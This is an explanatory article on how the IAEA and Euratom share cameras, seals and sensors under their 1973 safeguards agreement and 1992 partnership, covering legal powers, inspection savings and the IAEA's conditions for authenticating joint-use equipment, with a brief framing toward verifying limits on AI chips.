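# Joint-use safeguards equipment: how the IAEA and Euratom share cameras, seals and sensors, and what this offers AI compute monitoring

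## Why two inspectorates check the same nuclear plants

Nuclear safeguards are checks that nobody diverts nuclear material, chiefly uranium and plutonium, from its declared or peaceful use. Inspectors compare a plant's records with the material it holds. They count fuel assemblies, take samples, fix seals to containers and leave cameras running between visits. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does this work worldwide. In the European Union, the European Commission's safeguards service, usually called Euratom after the treaty it is based on, also inspects the same plants.

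The IAEA and Euratom often rely on the same instruments. An instrument is joint-use equipment when two or more parties use its data for their own purposes under agreed rules. Each inspectorate must still reach an independent conclusion, one it can defend without relying on another party's word. States that wanted to verify limits on one another's AI chips would face the same difficulty of drawing independent conclusions from shared equipment, probably with less initial trust.

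### Two bodies with different powers

Belgium, France, West Germany, Italy, Luxembourg and the Netherlands signed the treaty creating the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom) in Rome on 25 March 1957, and it took effect on 1 January 1958. The treaty's safeguards chapter had a commercial origin. Anne-Friederike Mildenstein, a legal officer at the Commission, explains in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Law Bulletin No. 114* (2026) that the United States, then the largest supplier of nuclear material, would export it only if it stayed in civilian use and remained traceable. The system also looked like a way to keep Germany from building nuclear weapons.

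Article 77 of the treaty requires the Commission to satisfy itself that users do not divert material from the use they declared, and that the Community keeps its safeguards promises to other countries and organisations. The Commission's energy department runs the inspections. The Commission's decisions can be challenged before the Court of Justice of the European Union, while the European Parliament has only a right to be heard.

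The IAEA also dates from 1957. It is an intergovernmental organisation that answers to its member states through a Board of Governors, and it can take a case to the United Nations Security Council. At first it applied safeguards mainly where states asked for them or where it had supported a project. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, requires every party that had not exploded a nuclear device before 1967 to accept IAEA safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear material. The treaty lets states conclude the necessary agreement with the IAEA individually or as a group. Euratom's members had suggested the group option because they wanted to keep their existing system.

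The two inspectorates check the same fuel for different purposes. Euratom checks whether the company or body running a plant is using material as declared. The IAEA checks whether a state has diverted material towards weapons, and since an Additional Protocol took effect in 2004, it also looks for undeclared material and activities. Euratom's remit starts earlier, at uranium ore, which the IAEA's ordinary safeguards procedures don't cover.

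Their enforcement powers differ even more. Euratom inspectors have access at all times to the places, data and people their work requires. If someone blocks an inspection, the Commission can ask the President of the Court for an order, and the President must decide within three days. If an operator breaks the rules, the Commission can issue a warning, withdraw special benefits, put the plant under outside administration or take away the nuclear material. Mildenstein's OECD Nuclear Energy Agency article records nine such decisions between 1990 and 2021. Eight were warnings, and the other put the German fuel maker ANF under administration in 1990.

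The IAEA has no comparable power over companies. Its Board can call on a state or Euratom to act. It can also report a failure to all IAEA members and the United Nations, cut off assistance, and suspend a member's rights. No standing court hears disputes over the IAEA's safeguards agreements. The agreements provide for arbitration, which no party has yet used.

Each inspectorate lacks a power the other has, as one case shows. IAEA inspectors, using their wider access under the Additional Protocol, found badly stored nuclear material at a site in an EU member state. The operator's books had listed it as used up, discarded or sent to waste. The IAEA passed on its findings but took no enforcement action, and the Commission issued a warning in June 2021. Mildenstein doubts that this was diversion. It looks more like bad bookkeeping, which a regulator that deals directly with operators can punish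 and the IAEA mostly cannot.

### The 1973 agreement and its two demands

Euratom was already inspecting the plants that the Non-Proliferation Treaty required the IAEA to verify. The parties settled the overlap in an agreement signed in Brussels on 5 April 1973. The IAEA published it as *The Text of the Agreement between Belgium, Denmark, the Federal Republic of Germany ...* (1973), usually called by its document number, INFCIRC/193. The agreement took effect on 21 February 1977, according to the recitals attached to the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (Euratom) 2025/492* (2025), and it now covers every EU member state except France.

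France is a nuclear-weapon state under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so it does not have to accept IAEA safeguards. The IAEA inspects only certain civil sites there, under a separate agreement in force since 1981. Euratom inspects French civil material generally but has no authority over material or installations that France has assigned to defence.

Article 3 of INFCIRC/193 sets out the central compromise. The IAEA's verification must include "independent measurements and observations", but the IAEA must also take "due account of the effectiveness of the Community's system of safeguards". Article 4 requires all parties to avoid "unnecessary duplication of safeguards activities".

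A Protocol that is legally part of the agreement sets out the details. The IAEA must take into account Euratom's existing inspection effort at a plant before setting its own. It inspects at the same time as Euratom, and must limit itself to observing Euratom's inspectors wherever that is enough to meet its goals. It may do more than observe during a visit only if it finds this essential and urgent and could not have foreseen the need. Euratom gives the IAEA its working papers for the inspections that the IAEA attended, and its reports for the rest.

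These duties conflict in ordinary work. Suppose a Euratom inspector counts 400 fuel assemblies in a storage pond. An IAEA inspector who counts them again duplicates the work, but one who writes down Euratom's number is relying on Euratom's count. The Protocol prefers a compromise in which the IAEA inspector watches the count, but this saves little work because the IAEA must still send someone. In the early years, the IAEA sent as many inspectors to observe as Euratom sent to inspect, a practice that both bodies agreed to abandon in 1992.

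Timing causes a similar conflict. A surprise visit is most useful when few people know about it, but Euratom has to take part in the IAEA's short-notice random inspections. The IAEA gives 24 to 48 hours' warning, so Euratom keeps inspectors on stand-by to attend. Mildenstein lists short-notice and unannounced visits among the legally unsettled points.

The agreement also limits how much the IAEA may inspect. It measures inspections in person-days (PDI), each of which is one inspector at one plant for one day or part of a day. A reactor may receive at most 50 PDI a year, a sixth of an inspector's 300-day year. For plants that handle plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 per cent, the yearly maximum is 30 × √E, where E is the plant's stock or annual throughput, whichever is larger. E is measured in "effective kilograms", a weight adjusted for how useful the material is for weapons. A kilogram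 of plutonium counts as one effective kilogram, so a plant with 900 kilograms of plutonium could receive up to 30 × 30 = 900 PDI a year, the same as three inspectors on site for 300 days each. For smaller plants of this type, the ceiling is never below 450 PDI. Within these limits, the agreement requires the IAEA to keep routine inspections to the minimum that works.

### Why a shared instrument helps

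Camera recording time does not count toward person-days of inspection (PDI). A camera can record all year at a reactor where the IAEA may spend only 50 PDI, and the two inspectorates can each analyze the same recording without both sending an inspector. INFCIRC/193 allows for this. Article 7 calls for instruments at selected points in a plant to keep costs down, and Article 74 lets the IAEA check that instruments work and are correctly calibrated.

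Sharing equipment still requires trust, but in the device rather than in the other inspectorate's staff. If Euratom bought the camera, installed it and holds the only key to its housing, an IAEA finding based on the camera's pictures still depends on Euratom. The IAEA therefore attaches conditions to any instrument it shares, and most of these amount to a few techniques that a camera can illustrate.

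A camera above a spent-fuel pond might record a frame every few minutes. An inspectorate closes the door of the camera's housing with a *seal*, a device that shows whether the door has been opened but does not prevent anyone from opening it. A simple seal is a numbered wire loop that nobody can undo without cutting it. Because the seal protects only the door, the housing itself has to be a *tamper-indicating enclosure*, one that shows visible or electronic traces if someone drills, pries or cuts into it. When each inspectorate puts its own seal on the door, neither can open the camera without the other noticing.

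The pictures need protection too, since they may travel over a plant's network or sit on a disk for months. The camera uses a pair of linked numbers called keys. It keeps the *private key* secret inside its housing and uses it to compute a *digital signature* for each picture and its time stamp. Anyone can have the matching *public key*, because it can be used to check signatures but not to make them, and there is no practical way to work out the private key from it. If someone alters a single pixel, the check fails. This gives both inspectorates *data authentication*, which is cryptographic evidence that the data came from a given sensor at a given time and have not changed since.

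The key pair matters for joint use because it lets both inspectorates check the camera's pictures without being able to forge them, as long as the private key never leaves the camera. A simpler scheme would give the camera and both inspectorates the same secret key. That would stop outsiders from forging pictures, but either inspectorate could still do so, and each would have to trust the other.

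*Encryption*, unlike signing, scrambles a picture so that only someone with the right key can read it. Here the reader owns the key pair. The camera encrypts the picture with the reader's public key, and only the reader's private key can decrypt it. To serve two readers, a designer can have the camera encrypt the picture once with a fresh random key, then encrypt one copy of that key for the IAEA and another for Euratom. Because signing and encryption are independent, a signed picture may be readable by everyone, and a picture that only one inspectorate can read may still be fake.

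A valid signature does not prove what was in front of the lens. If someone held up a photograph of a full pond, the camera would still sign the image correctly. Someone with access to the electronics before installation could also have copied the private key. Inspectors therefore need equipment authentication, meaning evidence that the device is the approved one and that nobody has altered it. This is slower and messier than checking a signature because it involves people, workshops and spare parts.

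### Sharing with the operator is harder

The IAEA and Euratom may disagree about cost or access, but both want the camera to detect any diversion of nuclear material. The operator is the party under inspection. It controls the building and the power supply, its staff walk past the equipment every day, and in the worst case it would be the one hiding something. It also has fair reasons to want its own instruments, for safety and for running the process, and to keep commercial data private.

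Under INFCIRC/193, one criterion for how intensively the IAEA inspects a plant is how far operators are "functionally independent" of Euratom's safeguards. The IAEA can rely more on Euratom's findings when the inspected company is less involved in producing them. An instrument that belongs to the operator and also supplies data to an inspectorate conflicts with that independence, so it needs stronger protection than one that two inspectorates own jointly.

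### Where the rules sit

The parties write down who may install or open what in several layers of documents, and the layers do not carry equal weight.

| Document | What it settles | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| INFCIRC/193 and its Protocol | Basic rights and duties | The IAEA, Euratom and all the states together |
| Subsidiary Arrangements, general part | How the procedures work in practice | The IAEA and Euratom |
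| Facility attachments, one per plant | Points the IAEA may visit, inspection frequency, coordination on site | The IAEA and Euratom |
| Partnership papers | Shared working methods for each type of plant | The Liaison Committee |

The IAEA may install its own equipment and apply its own seals only "if so agreed and specified in the Subsidiary Arrangements", which belong to the middle layers. Much of the daily practice of sharing is set out in the bottom row. Mildenstein argues in her OECD Nuclear Energy Agency article that a facility attachment should prevail over a partnership paper if they conflict, because the attachment is a legal document and the paper only a working one, but she knows of no such conflict so far. The ranking would matter if the two bodies came into dispute, because the most practical rules have the least legal force.

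The IAEA and Euratom try to resolve disagreements through the Liaison Committee, which the Protocol created with members from both bodies. The committee meets at a senior level at least once a year. It meets more often at a lower level, where officials deal with individual plants and inspection methods with the help of technical working groups. Officials refer issues they cannot settle to the senior level. If the senior level cannot settle them either, the committee can propose changes to the parties but cannot impose them.

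### What operators must accept

Both inspectorates need the plant's cooperation to install a camera. Euratom's rules on this cooperation are in Commission Regulation (Euratom) 2025/974, which took effect on 6 July 2025 and replaced a 2005 regulation. The European Commission (2025) reported from its own evaluation that the older regulation had gradually become less effective, mostly because technology and the nuclear sector had changed.

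The text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, requires the operator of a new reactor, fuel plant or large store to send a preliminary declaration as soon as it has defined the main design options, and a complete one at least 200 days before the first nuclear material is due. In the questionnaire for reactors, the operator describes how the layout will allow for seals, cameras, lasers and remote data transmission. Planning for this equipment early is cheaper than discovering after construction that no wall offers a clear view of the spent fuel pond.

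For each larger installation, the Commission then adopts a decision addressed to the operator. The decision must cover containment and surveillance (seals, cameras and similar devices), following arrangements agreed with the operator. So although Euratom inspectors have broad rights of access, the Commission negotiates with the operator over fixed equipment. The Commission pays the operator at cost for special services it requests, and only for work done after the two have signed an agreement on those costs.

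Once the equipment is in place, the operator must announce significant changes to the layout at least 20 days before work starts. If an unexpected change in containment makes it possible to remove material without authorisation, the operator must send a special report without delay. The most important provision for sharing is Article 32, which allows the Commission to pass information and data obtained under the regulation to the IAEA.

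### How much of the work is joint

At a conference in Rome in 2017, a Commission speaker said that around 60 per cent of Euratom's inspections were joint. Euratom had carried out 1,167 on-site inspections the year before, with a little over 130 inspectors, so roughly 700 a year were joint. These figures include the United Kingdom, which left Euratom in 2020. The joint share may well be higher today, because the United Kingdom, as a nuclear-weapon state, had opened only part of its civil nuclear industry to the IAEA, while Euratom inspected far more of it.

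Later figures are narrower in scope. Mildenstein, in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency bulletin, counts 82 unannounced or short-notice Euratom inspections in 2020 and 62 in 2021, some of them at the IAEA's request and together with its inspectors. The IAEA reported more than 3,150 verification activities in the field worldwide in 2024, at over 1,380 facilities and other locations. These are all counts of visits, so they don't include the cameras, seals and detectors that keep working after the inspectors leave.

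## The 1992 agreement to stop doing every inspection twice

Before 1992, a joint inspection usually took two sets of inspectors, who divided the work according to the plant and its material. At plants that handled only natural, depleted or low-enriched uranium, which cannot go into a weapon without further enrichment, Euratom's inspectors did the checks while the IAEA's inspectors watched. This was called the "observation" regime. At enrichment plants, and at plants with plutonium or highly enriched uranium that had not yet been through a reactor, the inspectors formed "joint teams" and did the checks together.

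Neither regime saved much labour. When the IAEA observed Euratom's inspections, it needed as many inspectors as Euratom did. The joint teams were supposed to help at the plants that needed the most inspection and to disturb operators less. In an article on both regimes in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency bulletin, Mildenstein writes that the teams instead systematically duplicated routine work and ran up unnecessary costs.

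Duplication was worst at plants that make reactor fuel. These plants took up 60 per cent of all inspection effort under INFCIRC/193, the 1973 safeguards agreement, according to *Safeguards in the European Union* (1995) by Thorstensen and Chitumbo, who were both managers in the IAEA's safeguards department. Only seven of the 129 facilities the paper lists in the countries concerned made fuel.

The IAEA alone spent 650 person-days of inspection (PDI) a year at one plant producing mixed-oxide (MOX) fuel, a blend of plutonium and uranium oxides. On the agreement's 300-day working year, that is more than two full-time inspectors. A second MOX plant took about 400 PDI. A plant making low-enriched uranium fuel took 450 under the observation regime. That is the full-time work of one and a half inspectors, largely spent watching other inspectors check material unsuited to weapons. Thorstensen and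 Chitumbo call these extreme cases but judge the effort much higher than such plants needed.

Laboratories also repeated each other's work. Inspectors take small samples of nuclear material so that a laboratory can measure what is in them. The IAEA and Euratom each sent their samples to their own laboratories. In 1990, the IAEA took more than 300 samples in the Euratom countries. Thorstensen and Chitumbo assume that Euratom took at least as many, for a total of more than 600, and estimate that about half would have been enough.

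The two bodies were also duplicating research spending by developing separate video surveillance systems. Inspectors trained on one system would later have had to learn the other before they could use its recordings.

### From a working group to a signature

The Liaison Committee, where the two bodies settle their disagreements, set up a working group at its senior level in September 1991. By April 1992 the group had delivered two reports. It recommended dropping both regimes and starting again with a partnership.

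On 28 April 1992, Hans Blix, the IAEA's Director General, and António Cardoso e Cunha, the European commissioner responsible for Euratom, signed what became known as the New Partnership Approach in Brussels. They agreed on the principles and left the details for each type of plant to a technical group, which began work that July.

The 1992 changes allowed the IAEA to put more of its resources into regions with weaker arrangements, according to World Nuclear News' *Blanket EU nuclear safeguards deal*. Thorstensen and Chitumbo mention one such region, the newly independent states of the former Soviet Union, where the IAEA had to build up safeguards.

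The details took years to work out. In November 1993, the British government told Parliament that it looked forward to the successful completion of negotiations on the approach (Hansard, 1993). That same month, the Liaison Committee agreed new working procedures for itself. In early 1995, the IAEA and Euratom were still preparing to bring the remaining types of plant under the new arrangements.

### What the two bodies agreed to share

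The best-known element of the 1992 agreement is the rule "one job, one person", under which one inspector does a task for both inspectorates and quality checks give the other inspectorate grounds to rely on the result. Joint teams had often worked this way informally before the agreement made it a principle.

A quality check on a small random sample is likely to expose careless or widespread false reporting, but it will usually miss a single false entry. Suppose a Euratom inspector identifies 400 fuel assemblies in a pond and an IAEA inspector rechecks 20 of them at random. If 40 of the 400 entries are false, the recheck has about an 88 per cent chance of finding at least one. If only one entry is false, the chance is 20 in 400, or 5 per cent. The IAEA therefore needs other evidence, such as seals and camera recordings, to detect isolated false entries.

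The agreement called for equipment to replace inspectors wherever possible, and for the two bodies to use the same instruments, methods and inspection plans. Mildenstein notes that they also arranged to buy hardware and software jointly and to train inspectors together. Joint use depends on these arrangements, because an inspector can service a camera on behalf of both bodies only if both own that model and have trained people to use it.

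The IAEA and Euratom also agreed to share laboratory capacity, so that fewer samples would leave the plants. They began doing research and development together, aiming for products that both would accept.

Euratom has duties under its own treaty that the IAEA does not have, and Mildenstein reports that the two bodies agreed to keep these separate from their common work under INFCIRC/193. Each also kept the right to decide which activities it needs to reach its own conclusions. Euratom therefore cannot veto a measurement that the IAEA considers necessary on the ground that Euratom doesn't need it.

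Operators had reasons to like the agreement, because under the old regimes they might face conflicting demands from two inspectorates and had to set aside staff for both. Thorstensen and Chitumbo list less intrusion, less time spent on inspections and common procedures among the benefits. In return, operators were to send precise information about production runs and shipments further in advance, so that the inspectorates could plan one visit well.

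### Swapping a camera at a reactor

The arrangement for ordinary power reactors is the clearest example of how a shared device can replace a person. It covered light-water reactors, the most common type, if they did not burn MOX fuel. The 1995 list included 40 such reactors.

Each reactor would have a full check of its stock once a year, called a physical inventory verification. Three interim inspections would follow at quarterly intervals, so that a diversion would not go unnoticed until the next annual check. Inspectors would make extra visits when spent fuel left the site.

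One inspector from either body could carry out an interim inspection, or the two bodies could divide these inspections equally. Three visits a year to each of 40 reactors makes 120 visits. If each body had previously sent one inspector to every visit, the change would save a combined 120 inspector-visits a year.

Suppose the inspector comes from Euratom. A sealed surveillance unit has been recording since the last visit, and the inspector replaces it with a new sealed one. A device attached to each unit logs where it was installed and where it was removed. IAEA and Euratom staff then review the recordings together in Luxembourg.

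The IAEA was not present when the unit changed hands, so each protection has to replace something an IAEA inspector would have seen. The seal shows whether anyone accessed the recording inside. The location device guards against someone leaving an untouched unit running in front of the wrong pond, or in a quiet room, and later presenting its recording as the real one. In the joint review, IAEA staff look at the pictures themselves instead of reading Euratom's summary of them.

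The arrangement left some gaps. In 1995, the two bodies were still developing a tamper-indicating device for one of the camera systems, so that system was not fully protected. A unit that has been taken down records nothing until its replacement is running, and the only inspector present during that time may work for Euratom. Inspectors have another chance to notice anything missed at the yearly stock check, but that may be up to a year later.

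The scheme was also new when Thorstensen and Chitumbo described it, and the IAEA and Euratom were still arranging to gain experience with it at selected reactors. Their account is good evidence of what the two bodies were willing to accept from each other, but weaker evidence of how well the scheme worked.

### How much of the saving came from sharing

The IAEA's inspection effort in these countries fell steeply within a few years. Thorstensen and Chitumbo give the following figures in PDI a year, and the percentages are calculated from them.

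| Where | Before | After | Fall | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the states under the agreement | about 3,000 | about 1,200 | 60% | Two large facilities shut down |
| German low-enriched fuel plant | 450 | 65 | 86% | The IAEA cut visits to those its own criteria required |
| First MOX plant | about 650 | 330 | 49% | The plant was not fully operating; inspectors dropped a labour-intensive tracking scheme |
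| Second MOX plant, 1993 | about 410 | 290 | 29% | None reported |
| Second MOX plant, forecast | about 410 | 150 | 63% | Depended on equipment still to be installed |

The overall fall of 60 per cent is the least informative of these numbers because it includes the two closures, and a closed plant needs little inspection under any arrangement. The fall amounts to 1,800 PDI, or a full year's work for six inspectors. The three plants in the table account for 825 PDI of it, which leaves 975. If the two closed facilities had each taken about 400 PDI, as the smaller MOX plant did, their closure would explain 800 of those 975.

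The German plant had the most impressive cut, but much of it had little to do with sharing. The IAEA's criteria set how often inspectors must visit each kind of plant. Under the old regimes, the IAEA attended more inspections in the Euratom countries than its criteria required, because it went along when Euratom inspected. It could have dropped these surplus visits without sharing anything. For plants of this type, the new arrangement set one stock check a year and no more than five interim inspections. Sharing did help at the remaining interim inspections, where one inspector was now enough.

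At the first MOX plant, inspectors had been following batches of mixed powder through the process and balancing the quantities, which took many people. They abandoned the scheme while the plant was running below capacity, so nobody can tell from the published figures how much of the fall would have lasted at full production.

The clearest evidence comes from the second MOX plant, where the IAEA normally sent one inspector to interim inspections and relied on "one job, one person" with quality checks. Its effort there fell by 29 per cent. This is a fair estimate of what dividing the labour can save at a demanding plant, although it comes from a single site.

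Equipment was forecast to cut inspection effort at the same plant by almost half, from 290 PDI to 150. Inspectors had been present continuously. With instruments monitoring the flow of material, they would come for four or five days a month and still meet the requirements for timely detection. In 1995, the two bodies had not finished installing the components on which this forecast depended.

All of these figures measure the IAEA's effort, so they cannot show how much Euratom saved, or whether it took on work that the IAEA had dropped. *The Changing Landscape of Non-proliferation and the EU* (Södersten, 2019) gives a rough indication of the later trend. It cites a 2003 estimate of about 2,000 Euratom inspections a year by about 200 inspectors, and notes that the number of inspections has been slowly decreasing. Too much else changed over those years to attribute the decline to the 1992 agreement.

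### Blix's line between partnership and delegation

When a Euratom inspector changes a camera alone, an IAEA conclusion will depend on that inspector's work. Blix knew that some governments would object to this, and he addressed it at the IAEA's Board of Governors in June 1992. He assumed that member states would accept a genuine partnership, but not arrangements "tantamount to a delegation of our safeguards tasks". The IAEA's main requirement, he said, was that an "equal partnership must guarantee the Agency's access to all necessary information" and allow it to reach independent conclusions.

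The concern went back to the negotiations over the 1973 agreement. Södersten explains that some Euratom members did not want IAEA inspectors in their plants, least of all Soviet ones. They preferred Euratom's inspectors, whom the Commission, unlike the IAEA, could assign to their home countries. If the IAEA had handed its work to Euratom, a German inspector could have cleared a German plant, and the rest of the world would have had to trust the result.

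Blix's distinction depends on what the IAEA can check for itself afterwards. If Euratom replaced a camera and only reported to the IAEA that the recording showed nothing unusual, the IAEA would have delegated the task, even if the report was honest. Under the reactor arrangement, the IAEA receives a sealed unit and a record of where it was installed, and can take part in reviewing the recording. If the unit's protections work, any cheating by a Euratom inspector would leave traces.

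Thorstensen and Chitumbo go further, writing that the IAEA performs all the activities its criteria require. This is hard to reconcile with an interim inspection at which the IAEA has nobody present. The claim holds only if examining the recordings counts as the inspection and installing the camera counts merely as delivering equipment. That reading is defensible, but it makes the IAEA's independence depend almost entirely on the seal, the location device and the review.

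It also relies on Euratom's competence, since a badly mounted camera is useless to both bodies. Thorstensen and Chitumbo spend much of their article on Euratom's qualifications: more than 30 years of inspections, its own analytical laboratories, a station for reviewing surveillance recordings, and facilities for checking seals and calibrating instruments. Few regional bodies had comparable capabilities in 1995, but Thorstensen and Chitumbo thought the IAEA could extend parts of the approach to other regions if the technical capabilities existed there and the IAEA could still reach independent conclusions.

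### Surprise visits and a missing partner

The 1992 arrangements were designed for inspections that both bodies could plan together, such as a quarterly camera change scheduled months ahead. Since then, the IAEA has moved towards fewer and less predictable inspections, and most of the disputes come from this shift.

The IAEA can apply "integrated safeguards" in a state once it has used its wider access under the Additional Protocol to conclude that the state has diverted no declared material and has no undeclared material or activities. It describes integrated safeguards as the "optimum combination" of all the measures available to it. In practice, they mean less routine inspection in countries with a good record. The changeover in the EU was complete by the beginning of 2010 (Koutsoyannopoulos, Kahnmeyer et al., 2013, *Implementation of Euratom Safeguards*), and the IAEA and Euratom revised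 their arrangements for the main types of plant to match.

Relations between the IAEA and the European Commission had not been entirely smooth. IAEA's *Addressing Verification Challenges* (2007), the proceedings of an October 2006 symposium, reports that the EU's energy commissioner, Andris Piebalgs, was gratified that high-level contact between the two had "recently resumed", so it must have lapsed earlier.

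Integrated safeguards reduced the number of quarterly interim inspections, which the 1992 scheme had made easy to share, and partly replaced them with random inspections. This makes sense for the IAEA because each visit has to deter more when visits are less frequent, and operators can't prepare for a date they can't predict.

The random visits are the hard part for Euratom because it has to keep inspectors on standby. Mildenstein writes in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency bulletin that this works only if the IAEA supplies additional information. Inspectors waiting to be called to an unknown plant can't inspect anything else, so waiting takes up some of the labour that the two bodies saved on routine visits. Neither body appears to have published how much.

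Mildenstein records that IAEA inspectors carried out some unannounced inspections without telling the Commission beforehand. If one inspector can do a job for both bodies, as "one job, one person" implies, this raises the awkward question of whether Euratom needs to be there when an IAEA inspector is already at the plant.

Mildenstein considers it legally complex to apply the rule in full without Euratom's involvement, and advises caution. She has a good argument, because the Protocol to the 1973 agreement has the IAEA inspect at the same time as Euratom and leaves the general planning of inspections with Euratom. But she is a legal officer at the Commission, which has an interest in staying involved.

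Some of the evidence for the opposing view dates from the original deal. In 1995, IAEA officials said the reactor arrangement let a single inspector "from either organization" do an interim inspection. On that description, an IAEA inspector could already work alone, with Euratom relying on the result. The two accounts may not contradict each other, because a working arrangement ranks below the Protocol and both bodies had agreed to it in advance. They have no such agreement for an unannounced visit by the IAEA alone.

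In 1992 the worry was that the IAEA would depend on Euratom's word. When an IAEA inspector works alone, Euratom has to depend on the IAEA, although it too has a legal duty to satisfy itself that operators have diverted nothing. The 1992 remedy would also work here, with Euratom reviewing recordings and seal data from the IAEA's visit as the IAEA does with Euratom's. Both would need equipment they can rely on, and the IAEA would have to be willing to share what it collects.

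### One plan for each state

Under its "state-level concept", the IAEA now draws up an approach for each country, using objectives common to all states with comprehensive safeguards agreements and adding factors specific to that country. The partnership arrangements instead set one method for each type of plant, wherever in the EU it is.

Under the 1992 arrangement, two identical reactors on either side of a border would get the same cameras and the same visits. Under state-level planning, they could be treated differently if the IAEA assessed their countries differently. Euratom would then have to run two regimes for one kind of plant, or keep to its own schedule and lose part of the benefit of sharing. National plans also don't fit the way Euratom works, because its treaty gives it authority over plants throughout the EU.

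This is harder to resolve because the IAEA's state-level approaches are internal papers, whereas Euratom is a party to the arrangements that govern each plant. Mildenstein therefore wants the Commission to check that state-level planning does not discriminate between member states, though its outcomes may vary.

The IAEA answers the charge of discrimination by pointing to the common objectives and by limiting each state's plan to measures its legal agreements already allow. It also has to take the charge seriously from outside the EU. If it did less in EU countries merely because they had a regional inspectorate, states without one could complain that they carried a heavier burden for the same promise.

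IAEA staff recognised early that state-level planning would conflict with some of the partnership arrangements. Mildenstein thinks the two bodies will have to reconsider those arrangements, and cites a 2007 paper by Murakami and IAEA colleagues, *Beyond NPA and toward Integrated Safeguards in Countries of the European Union*, in support. Murakami was then director of the IAEA operations division that Thorstensen had led in 1995 and that had negotiated the savings.

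In June 2011, senior managers of the IAEA and Euratom agreed to set up a "Reflection Group" on their cooperation. According to Koutsoyannopoulos and colleagues, the group was to identify how, and under what conditions, the IAEA could make better use of Euratom's system. The Commission proposed that the IAEA add a regional level to its planning, or at least consider regional factors. This would have let the IAEA formally take Euratom's existence into account when deciding how much to inspect.

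Södersten reports a more radical view among some commentators, that Euratom should follow the IAEA and cut back its own inspections because non-proliferation work within the EU is redundant. This would remove much of the duplication, but it is hard to reconcile with the Commission's treaty duty to check what operators do with their material, which applies whether or not anyone suspects their governments of seeking nuclear weapons.

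Mildenstein thinks the two systems can coexist because the partnership covers plants and their operators, while the state-level concept covers a country as a whole. That is a reasonable reading of the law, but in a plant the same camera supplies data to both systems, and someone still has to decide how often an inspector comes to service it and on whose behalf.

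## The IAEA's conditions for relying on shared equipment

Before the IAEA relies on an instrument that someone else also uses, it settles who may open the device, who may change its software and who sees the data. *Considerations for Joint Use of Equipment* (Tolk and Zendel, 2009) gives a detailed public account of the IAEA's conditions. Tolk worked at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory, and Zendel at the IAEA. The IAEA has since published parts of this policy in its glossary and in guides for nuclear plant designers.

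### The case for and against sharing

Many modern plants are highly automated, and much of their nuclear material moves through areas that people rarely enter. Measuring it there requires sophisticated and often expensive instruments that become part of the plant. Tolk and Zendel think sharing these instruments is the only viable way for the IAEA to meet its goals at such plants.

A shared instrument can give the IAEA data it could not get with its own equipment, for example when the operator's detector already occupies the only good position inside a shielded cell. Sharing also lets the partners split the costs of buying, running and maintaining equipment. It can spare the operator a second set of measurements and reduce the radiation dose to inspectors and technicians. Finch, Hamel and colleagues (2019), in *An Analysis of Shared-Use Equipment for Safeguards*, add that the number of plants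 the IAEA has to inspect has grown faster than its budget.

Most of the drawbacks of sharing an instrument come from what the partner learns. The partner knows exactly how well the instrument performs and may see its data directly, and Tolk and Zendel warn that both make the instrument easier to defeat. The IAEA may also struggle to show that the data are genuine, and outsiders may doubt that its conclusions are independent. Finch and colleagues point out that sharing also concerns operators, because some of the data may be commercially sensitive.

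The protections needed for sharing can also cost more than a second instrument. If a detector costs €20,000 and the protections add €30,000, buying two detectors is cheaper. Sharing equipment to save money therefore makes most sense where a second instrument would be very expensive or would not fit. For the IAEA and Euratom, cheaper devices such as cameras can still be worth sharing because this saves inspectors' time.

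### Approving a device for one particular use

Each joint-use arrangement needs the approval of the Deputy Director General who heads the IAEA's safeguards department. The IAEA repeated this rule in its 2018 design guide for spent-fuel facilities, but added that a delegate may give the approval. It makes sense to decide this at a senior level, because staff working at a plant would benefit directly from the savings but the IAEA as a whole would have to defend a doubtful conclusion.

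Under the same guide, the equipment may belong to the IAEA, a national or regional authority, the operator or a third party. Whoever owns it, the IAEA must be able to establish that the data are authentic and must keep its right to make independent measurements and observations.

According to its safeguards glossary (IAEA, 2022), the IAEA authorises joint-use equipment for the scenarios described in the joint-use arrangement, so a partner cannot share an approved device in some other way. The glossary has no legal status, but it shows how the IAEA understands its own procedure.

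Every IAEA instrument undergoes a vulnerability assessment, in which specialists look for ways to defeat it. Tolk and Zendel require a second assessment for shared equipment, covering the system as the partners will use it. For example, the IAEA might have approved a radiation detector for a locked room that only its inspectors enter. In a shared arrangement, the operator's staff might work in that room every day and receive the readings live. The first assessment would not have considered how someone could use that access and those readings to defeat the detector.

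The IAEA also wants to take part early in the design of the plant and the instrument. Tolk and Zendel write that adding authentication to a finished design has proved costly and may be impossible. They want tamper-indicating enclosures around the sensor and its data cables, and they want the data digitally signed before anyone could alter it. An ordinary industrial detector may send unsigned readings down an exposed cable. To fix this later, engineers would have to fit new electronics into a housing that has no room for them, or protect the whole length of the cable.

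The IAEA gave similar advice in its 2019 design guide for reprocessing plants, which chemically separate plutonium and uranium from spent fuel. It also advised the partners to agree early on how to share the resources for buying, installing, calibrating and maintaining the equipment.

Tolk and Zendel write that the IAEA can accept equipment that falls short of the conditions if the partners agree on extra measures to make up for the weakness. The IAEA may also check whether data from an operator's unprotected instruments are consistent with other evidence.

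The 2019 guide goes further, suggesting that the IAEA may be able to leave some sensors unauthenticated if it can compare their data with data from independent or authenticated ones. Suppose an unprotected sensor shows 200 litres leaving one tank, and a protected sensor shows 200 litres arriving in the next. The operator would have to falsify the protected sensor's reading as well to hide a diversion between the tanks. The comparison is much weaker if both sensors depend on the same calibration, because one error could affect both.

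### What the partner gives up

Equipment in a joint-use arrangement stays under IAEA seals or common seals, which serve both parties. The partner cannot open the equipment unless the IAEA is present, even if the partner owns it and needs it every day.

Tolk and Zendel acknowledge that this can cause trouble when equipment fails. If a shared detector stops working on a Friday night, an operator who needs it to run the process can either wait for an inspector or break the seal. If someone breaks a seal in an emergency, the IAEA expects to be notified by the fastest available means. Even an honest emergency repair can be expensive, because inspectors may have to measure material again if they can no longer show that nobody has touched it.

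The IAEA must also approve and install all software upgrades and patches. Otherwise, a partner could change how the instrument works without breaking a seal. According to the glossary, if someone has compromised a component critical to a device's security, the IAEA cannot authenticate information from that device or use it to draw independent conclusions.

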